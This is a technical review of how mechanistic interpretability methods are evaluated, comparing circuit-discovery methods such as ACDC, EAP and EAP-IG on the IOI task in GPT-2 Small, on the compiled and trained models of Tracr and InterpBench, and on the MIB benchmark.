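# Evaluating mechanistic interpretability: comparing circuit-discovery methods and testing causal claims about models

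## What is being evaluated: a discovery method or a claim about a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers typically pick one behaviour, look for the parts of the network that matter for it, and try to work out what each part does. Much of the work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and much of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and researchers have since proposed circuits for tasks such as completing a range of years or filling in the documentation of a Python function.

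People found the first circuits by hand, but software now does much of the searching. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of thirteen discovery methods, procedures that take a model and a task and return a circuit or a ranking of components. A researcher might want to know which of these methods finds circuits best, or whether a specific claim about one model is true, for instance that four particular components suppress a repeated name. These questions need different experiments, and a method can do very well in a comparison of methods yet return a circuit that leads to the wrong conclusion about the claim.

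### The model as a graph

A standard example in the field is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The likely wrong answer is "John", the subject, which appears twice. Researchers usually study this task in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which is far smaller than current models and therefore small enough to analyze in detail.

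A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input. If y₀ stands for the encoded input tokens and yⱼ for the output of component j, then component i computes

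yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + the sum of yⱼ over all earlier components j).

Because the input is a sum, we can treat each term in it as a separate connection. This makes the model a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with an edge from every node to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. A circuit usually keeps at most a few per cent of the edges.

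At the last position, the model converts the total into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

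The same paper contains the best-known circuit for the task, which has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found it by tracing influence backwards from the logits. They matched the main groups of heads to a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where they reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

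Of the remaining classes, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until someone disables the regular Name Movers, and then perform the same function. Later work often treats this circuit as the correct answer, although nobody has proved it correct. It is therefore a reference circuit rather than a known circuit, which is correct by construction because someone built or trained the model to implement it.

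### Removing and swapping activations

All of this evidence comes from interventions. An activation is the value that a component produces on a given prompt. Ablation replaces it with zero, with a mean over many prompts or with its value on another input, to remove the information it carries. Wang and colleagues used means over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the information that a name appears at a given position but remove which name it is. The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

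Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a counterfactual input, a prompt that differs from the original in a chosen respect, to see how the output changes. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave an apple to", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. One runs the model on the Sally prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the original prompt with one head's output replaced by the stored value. If the logit difference collapses, that head carried information about the repeated name.

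The counterfactual therefore determines which question the experiment answers. A head that only raises the probability of names in general will behave much the same on both prompts, so patching will not identify it. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

To run a circuit on its own, one keeps the activations on its edges and ablates every edge outside it. Faithfulness is the closeness of the result to the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

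f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.3 and the circuit 2.7. Then f = 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of what the ablation destroyed. A value of 1 means that circuit and model have the same average logit difference. They may still disagree on individual prompts, since the formula compares only averages. Values above 1 are possible too, for example when a circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer.

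Papers define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues subtract no baseline and report the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46 out of 3.56. This is why their circuit is often said to recover 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness concerns where a computation happens, while an interchange intervention also tests a description of what the computation is. For example, a description might say that the model stores the repeated name and then outputs the other one, and that the S-Inhibition Heads hold the stored name. The stored name is "John" on the original prompt and "Mary" on the counterfactual "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The test keeps the original prompt and makes the same swap in both the description and the model. In the description, the swap sets the stored name to "Mary", which changes the answer to "John". In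 the model, it replaces the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads with those they had on the counterfactual. If the model then also answers "John", it agrees with the description on this pair of prompts.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the model and the description give the same output. The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a correct summary of a complicated one.

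### How discovery methods search for a circuit

The most direct method patches each edge in turn and records how much the output changes. This is slow with tens of thousands of edges, and it tests each edge only with the rest of the model intact. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a search that removes edges as it tests them. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output to the input, patching one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if patching it raises the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's by less than a chosen threshold. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Later tests run on a partly pruned model, so the order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the result.

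Gradient methods avoid the edge-by-edge search. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching, or EAP. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the two prompts by the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation:

score = (e_counterfactual − e_original) · ∂L/∂e.

EAP approximates the patching effects of all edges at once, using two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores correlated only weakly with the exact patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

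EAP takes the slope at a single point, so if the curve is flat there, an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues developed a variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), that averages the slope over several points (they used five) on the line between the counterfactual and the original input.

Learned masks treat the search as an optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a number z between 0 and 1. The component at the end of the edge receives z times the original activation plus (1 − z) times the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while driving most of them towards 0. Edges with z above a cut-off are then kept. Adjusting the numbers together lets the method account for edges that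 matter only in combination, but it takes more computing time. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) timed both approaches on IOI with one GPU. EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,921.

### Ranking procedures and testing propositions

A benchmark evaluates a discovery method. Mueller and colleagues ran discovery methods on up to eleven combinations of model and task, from IOI in GPT-2 Small to school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, and scored the circuits at ten sizes. The sample consists of model–task pairs, and the result is a ranking of the methods. A version of EAP-IG did best on average, but on the harder science questions plain EAP came closer to the full model, with an average distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.18 against 0.22. The average is still the sensible guide for someone choosing a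 method for a new model. Using ten times as many IOI prompts would make a few of the eleven scores more precise, but would not show how the methods perform on a twelfth pair.

A claim test assesses a proposition about one model. It samples inputs and interventions, and the result either supports or refutes the proposition. For example, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the published IOI circuit contains only edges that it needs. They found that it does not, because they could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found the circuit by hand, so rankings of discovery methods have no bearing on this result.

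IOI also shows that a claim about a circuit can be false even when a top-ranked method found the circuit. On this task in GPT-2 Small, the leading methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark nearly tie, with average distances of 0.02 for exact patching and 0.03 for EAP, EAP-IG and a learned mask, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Gu and colleagues examined an EAP circuit for the same task and model, with about 94% of the edges removed, and found that some of the four S-Inhibition Heads were missing. These heads work together, so each gets a low score by itself. A mask-based search that started from an EAP pass that removed fewer edges kept all four.

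The claim "this circuit contains all the heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name" is false of the EAP circuit if Wang and colleagues are right about what those heads do. The benchmark result is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding because the benchmark averages over many circuit sizes and they looked at one. A single case cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that a near-perfect ranking does not guarantee that such a claim is true.

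Ranking first on a benchmark would not show that a claim about a method's circuit is true, either. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers and found it about as faithful as the full one. A benchmark that rewards faithfulness at small sizes would favor a method that returns something like this naive circuit. Yet the claim "only the heads in this circuit can move the name to the output" would be wrong. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads moved the name to the output instead.

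A claim about a circuit's algorithm can be wrong even when the circuit contains the right heads. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. They inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. An algorithm that removes every repeated name would have no name left to output on these prompts. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

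| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit's success on the new prompts is partly an artefact of the ablation. Only the second "John" keeps a path into the heads that detect repetition, so the experiment itself marks that name as the one to avoid. The full model has no such help, and its weaker performance suggests that the published algorithm is at least partly right. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts and found that the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But Nainani and colleagues found that it still favours "Mary" about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. The claim that "GPT-2 Small removes the repeated name and outputs the other" may therefore hold for standard IOI prompts,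 but it fails as a general account of how the model identifies indirect objects. A better discovery method could not fix this, because the counterexample comes from the intact model.

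## Comparing methods on models whose circuit is known

Comparing circuit-discovery methods requires a reference circuit to score them against, and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is a poor one. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched one component at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts. Patching a component in the published circuit made the answer wrong 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, where patching made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who published the circuit, did not study that layer, so it is missing from the reference circuit and a method that correctly included it would score lower.

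This cannot happen when the circuit is known, but someone has to build the model around the circuit. They can either compile a program directly into weights or train a network until its internals follow the program.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program written in the language RASP into a working transformer. RASP's instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. An elementwise instruction transforms the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses which positions to read and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

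The main example in the Tracr paper is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x" the right output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. Tracr represents the program as a graph, works out every value that each variable can take, and translates each instruction into an MLP layer or an attention head. It then assigns each variable directions in the residual stream that no other variable may use. The resulting model keeps 14 numbers per position, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. One MLP layer writes the mark and one attention head averages the marks. The model's other two layers do nothing, so the circuit runs from the input through that MLP layer and then that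 head to the output.

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and its variables never share directions, whereas trained transformers seem to pack many features into the same space. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights for this task and found a KL divergence of 6.87 between the Tracr model and a normally trained one, against 0.16 for a model built with their own method. A discovery method could do well on Tracr models just because their sparsity and separate variables make the circuit easier to find.

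Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned projection. A compressed model that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It stored each token's target position as a single number, while the original used one slot per possible position. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly, so it no longer had the known circuit that makes compiled models useful for comparing methods.

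### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) addresses this by training the network's internals as well as its output. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) pair each variable in a program with a part of a network. They run both on one input, replace the variable and its paired part with the values they take on a second input, and train the network to match the program's resulting output. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a correct causal abstraction of the network.

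A tiny example shows why right answers are not enough. The program computes "a and b". The network has two hidden units, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed description is that h₁ carries a and h₂ carries b. One test of this takes the input where only b is true and replaces h₁ with its value from the input where only a is true. Both variables are now true in the program, so it outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single IIT update raised the IIA to 100% and left the network's outputs without swaps unchanged.

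However, IIT only swaps values in the parts of the network that have a counterpart in the program, so it can miss the effects of the other parts. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. One node is paired with the program and outputs 3x + 2, while two spare nodes output x and −x. The network is always right and passes every IIT test. For example, if x = 1 and the paired node takes its value from x = 4, both program and network output 14. But if the spare node that outputs x takes its value from x = 4 instead, the network's output changes from 5 to 8. The spare nodes therefore affect the output, even though the supposed circuit leaves them out.

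Strict IIT adds a loss for this case. Write N for the network, P for the program, y for the correct answer on input b, and N[V←s](b) for the network's output on b when V has its value from another input s. The three losses compare

- N(b) with y (behaviour loss),
- N[Π(V)←s](b) with P[V←s](b), where V is a variable in the program and Π(V) the part of the network paired with it (IIT loss),
- N[U←s](b) with y, where U is a node with no counterpart in the program (strictness loss).

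The comparison uses cross-entropy for tasks with discrete answers and squared error for numerical ones. The strictness loss would penalise the network above for answering 8 instead of 5.

Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on validation data. Strict IIA is the share of swaps on unpaired nodes that leave the output unchanged. In models trained with plain IIT, which lacks the strictness loss, some nodes outside the intended circuit had large effects. With strict IIT, swapping such a node changed at most 9% of outputs in one model and at most 4% in the others.

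In its original form, strict IIT swaps only one spare node at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this could miss the effect of two spare nodes that hold the same information, because a later layer might ignore a change to only one of them. They instead include each spare node in the swap with probability 50%, so that sometimes all of them change at once.

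InterpBench, the collection that came out of this work, has 86 models, 85 built from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues also use an InterpBench model in MIB. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models. Gupta and colleagues later added the other 69 using the 50% rule, and many of these narrowly fail the original test. One that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.6% strict IIA.

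### Scoring a ranking of edges

Most discovery methods give each edge a score, and edges in the known circuit should score higher than the rest. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random edge of the known circuit scores above a random edge outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model has ten edges, three of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those three 1st, 2nd and 5th. Pairing each circuit edge with each non-circuit edge gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The circuit edges in 1st and 2nd place each rank above all seven non-circuit edges, and the one in 5th place ranks above five of them. The method therefore orders 19 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.905.

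Suppose we keep the top three edges as our circuit. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's edges that we kept. Both are 2/3. A method can therefore have an AUROC above 0.9 and still produce a circuit in which one edge in three is wrong.

The gap can get much bigger in larger models, where circuits make up a small share of the edges. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, its circuit has ten, and a method ranks those ten 11th to 20th. Each circuit edge ranks above 980 of the 990 others, so the AUROC is 0.99. But a researcher who keeps the top ten edges gets none of the circuit. AUROC is reasonable for comparing overall rankings, but precision and recall at the circuit's size are closer to what matters for reading the circuit.

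ACDC returns a circuit instead of scores, so Gupta and colleagues ran it at many thresholds to trace the curve used to compute the AUROC. They also merged the query, key and value inputs of each attention head, because strict IIT controls what a head does but not which of these inputs it uses.

### The 2024 ranking

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns a mask over nodes and one that learns a mask over edges. ACDC matched EAP-IG and outperformed the other three.

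| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's 16 results is higher than one chosen at random from the other method's results, so 0.5 means no difference. The clearest new result was for node subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues had found about as good as ACDC when they scored both mostly against hand-found circuits.

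Gupta and colleagues say they used an unpaired test, but with two groups of 16, an effect of 0.541 would give a p-value of around 0.7, not the reported 0.028. The reported values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. On that reading, ACDC beats edge subnetwork probing fairly consistently but by small margins. They also conclude that EAP-IG is "as good as" ACDC, which is a stronger claim than the data support. With 16 models, a p-value of 0.099 means that the test found no clear difference, and it could easily have missed a modest one.

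Plain EAP may have done so badly because the models' gradients were very small. Gupta and colleagues found this when they inspected the models, and the cause was possibly that they had trained them all the way to 100% IIA and strict IIA. When a model assigns very high probability to its answer, small changes barely affect its output, and EAP-IG was designed to fix this flat-slope problem. The explanation is plausible because the two methods are otherwise very similar, but it also means that the training procedure may have caused EAP's poor result.

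### A larger pool and learned methods

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) extended InterpBench to test whether a network can learn to find circuits. Their method, graph circuit learning (GCL), trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits. The network takes each edge's activations on two prompts, along with gradients, and predicts whether the edge is in the circuit. It can then score the edges of a new model without further training. They also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It fits a new edge-scoring network to each model without using known circuits.

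Training across models requires more cases than InterpBench offered, so Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs from TracrBench, a public collection of RASP programs. They trained each model with strict IIT, reloaded it and checked whether it reproduced the program on new inputs. Only 8 passed, 21 failed, and one program did not compile in time. The benchmark therefore represents algorithms that strict IIT can train into a small transformer, and these may be easier to find than the others.

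They then looked for near-copies among the 92 available models, 84 from InterpBench and the 8 new ones. They found that 48 of the InterpBench models had the same circuit as one of 8 others. Many of the later programs apply one function to each number, such as doubling, squaring or taking the sine, and Tracr can turn any of these functions into a single MLP layer, so their circuits can be the same. Averaging over all 86 InterpBench models would count a few simple circuits many times.

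Tan and colleagues dropped the duplicates, one defective model and two models that were too close to test cases, which left 25 models for training and validation and 16 for testing. They grouped models with matching programs, behaviour or circuits, and never split a group between the two sets. The 16 test models all come from different groups, but the other 25 form only 7 groups, so GCL had far fewer than 25 distinct examples to learn from.

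Tan and colleagues compute their main score from circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC on this score, followed by PGExplainer with 0.950 and GCL with 0.946. ACDC and EAP scored slightly lower. But in the smallest models, which have just 110 edges, the three smallest sizes each allow less than one edge, so the ROC curve is based on few points. The order of the methods changed when Tan and colleagues used every available threshold instead.

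| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall | Distance from perfect faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

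Precision and recall are calculated for circuits no larger than the known one. The last column is a mean over the 16 test models, and the others are medians. GCL's AUROC here comes from a different version of the network, selected for this score during validation. The comparison is not perfectly even because ACDC and subnetwork probing have at most 16 thresholds, while the other methods have one for every distinct score.

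The learned methods are competitive on the ten-size score, but the standard ones recover more of the circuit when the size is limited. At that size, GCL finds less than half of the known edges, despite an AUROC of about 0.95. Using the graph seems to help GCL. When Tan and colleagues stopped edges from exchanging information, median AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.926. That drop is small, given that each AUROC figure varies by about 0.014 between random seeds. Precision fell more, from 0.534 to 0.381.

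Edge subnetwork probing differs from the other methods in that its circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour almost as well as ACDC's, yet miss more than half of the known edges at the known circuit's size. Its training objective rewards preserving behaviour, which sets of edges other than the known circuit can evidently do too. A benchmark based on faithfulness alone would rank this method near the top.

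Plain EAP also looks much better than it did in 2024, with the second-highest precision. The two studies used different sets of models and different ways of turning scores into circuits, so it is hard to say why. EAP's last place in 2024 does not seem to hold across studies.

### How far the results carry over

InterpBench models are small. The largest test model in Tan and colleagues' study has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 Small. More importantly, each InterpBench model runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks, so a discovery method has to separate the task being studied from the others. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which several circuits share an MLP layer, which would be a harder test, but they did not get as far as checking whether individual neurons took on several roles.

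*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that makes no interventions. It records activations and uses sparse regression to predict later components from earlier ones. On 16 InterpBench models, its circuits were about as accurate as those of the leading intervention-based methods and took much less computation to find. This would be encouraging if it carried over to language models, but it may reflect the simplicity of these models. In a model with only one algorithm, components that vary together are likely to be part of the same computation, which is a much less safe assumption in a language model.

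The training may also favour some methods over others. Strict IIT trains a model so that swapping activations between inputs at nodes outside the circuit does not change the output. ACDC uses the same kind of swap to search for edges, so the models are in effect trained to suit it, while their small gradients put EAP at a disadvantage. GCL might also benefit, by learning to recognise traces that strict IIT leaves in a network. Its held-out models all come from the same training procedure, so testing on them could not reveal this.

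Other kinds of ablation raise doubts about the known circuits. The strictness loss allows a node outside the circuit to contribute a constant, because swapping in the node's value from another input leaves the constant unchanged. If a node always adds 5 and a later layer subtracts it, swapping has no effect, but setting the node to zero shifts the output by 5. Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing a typical node outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs in a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. They fairly point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, but they also concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

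Mean ablation appears to do little harm when applied to one node outside the known circuit at a time, but it does when applied to all of them together. With all of them ablated, the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens never came within 0.05 of the right answer, and accuracy across the 14 classification models ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural activations that result from ablating many nodes at once. The same pattern would appear if the nodes outside the circuit compensated for one another, and the 16 main models predate the fix for that problem. Which edges count as correct therefore depends partly on the ablation, and a method that uses a different ablation from the one used in training may lose points for edges that do matter.

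Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on such small models may not represent larger ones. They argue that InterpBench is still a minimum test, because methods that cannot find the circuit here will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. Under this argument, a method could still pass on InterpBench and fail on other models.

Even so, a method that fails on InterpBench should not always be ruled out. Ruling it out assumes that InterpBench models are easier in every respect that matters, and their small gradients suggest that they are not. Plain EAP did clearly worse than the other methods on InterpBench in 2024, but it did well in Syed and colleagues' comparison with hand-found circuits and on IOI in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Neither result proves that EAP found the true circuit, but both are evidence against rejecting a method solely because it failed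 on InterpBench.

Lindner and colleagues had been more cautious about Tracr. They too called compiled models a minimum bar, but added that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, are a likely example. Gupta and colleagues left them out of their evaluation because their benchmark models have too few features for a meaningful test.

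It is reasonable to infer only that a failure on InterpBench counts against a method to the extent that the cause of the failure is also present in language models. Flat slopes partly meet this condition, because they occur in ordinary models, but training to 100% on both tests may make them far more common. One could check this by training models on the same programs to a slightly lower standard and seeing whether EAP improves.

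## Comparing methods on trained language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so AUROC, precision and recall cannot be computed, but a benchmark can still compare the faithfulness of the circuits that different methods find. Earlier papers had mostly compared methods on one or two tasks, each with its own definition of faithfulness, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to standardize the comparison. Its circuit track ranks discovery methods, and its causal-variable track tests methods that look for a specific quantity, such as a carried digit, in a model's activations.

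### Tasks, models and circuit size

The four tasks in the circuit track are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, a multiple-choice task (MCQA) whose questions contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

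The comparison includes a model on a task only if the model performs that task reasonably well. GPT-2 Small gets 6% of the MCQA questions right, so it appears only under IOI. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into single digits, which rules them out for arithmetic. This leaves eleven model-task combinations, or twelve if addition and subtraction count separately.

Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, because the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. The IOI counterfactual replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name, and the arithmetic counterfactual uses different numbers. The multiple-choice counterfactuals change the order or the labels of the options so that a different label is correct.

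Entrants develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data, so a circuit that only works for particular names should score lower. The test set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for MCQA, so small differences in MCQA scores mean little.

Some methods select edges, while others select whole components or single neurons, by which Mueller and colleagues mean single dimensions of a component's output. To compare them, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

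|C| = the sum, over all edges (u, v) in the circuit, of (neurons of u in the circuit) / (all neurons of u).

In GPT-2 Small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, because the query, key and value inputs of each later head count separately. A circuit that keeps the whole head includes all 409, which is 1.3% of the model's edges. Keeping 192 of the head's 768 output dimensions counts as about 102 edges. A method that selects individual edges can keep only the one that matters.

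### Two scores from one curve

Most methods rank edges and leave the size of the circuit open. MIB therefore measures faithfulness f at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Plotting f against the proportion k of edges kept gives a curve, and MIB summarises it in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. MIB approximates both with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the gap between two neighbouring sizes by the average of the values at those sizes.

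Suppose that f is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.0 at sizes 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Over that range,

CPR = 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.91.

The distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so

CMD = 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

Circuits that matched the model at all three sizes would have a CMD of 0 but a CPR of 0.90, which is slightly worse than the CPR of the circuits in the example. If the example's middle value rose from 1.2 to 1.4, CPR would improve to 1.00 and CMD would worsen to 0.26.

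CPR measures how well a method finds the components that push the model towards the right answer. CMD measures how well it finds the components that together reproduce what the model does, including those that work against the right answer, like the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 Small. MIB therefore builds different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR, it keeps the edges with the highest scores, which leaves out edges with a negative effect. For CMD, it keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues had selected edges by absolute score for the same reason, although they expected signed scores to give circuits that perform better.

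A single set of circuits cannot score very well on both CPR and CMD. At every circuit size, |1 − f| is at least f − 1, so CMD is at least CPR − 1. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG, has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. This is possible only because the two scores come from different circuits.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half of the edges gets 40% of the weight, and the five sizes up to 2% together get 3.4%. If a method's circuits did nothing up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% on, its CMD would be 0.034. That rounds to the 0.03 that several leading methods get on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where 2% of the edges is about 650. A low CMD therefore does not show that a method finds good circuits of the size people usually try to interpret.

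The same weighting explains the scores of random rankings. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because f rises from about 0 at half the edges to 1 for the full model. Its CMD is about 0.75. These scores are the practical baselines, though a method can do worse.

### The baseline results

The table gives CMD on the public test set for five of the eleven combinations. The first column instead gives the AUROC on MIB's InterpBench model, whose known circuit is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

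| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | – |
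| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Node patching, approximate | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Node patching with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
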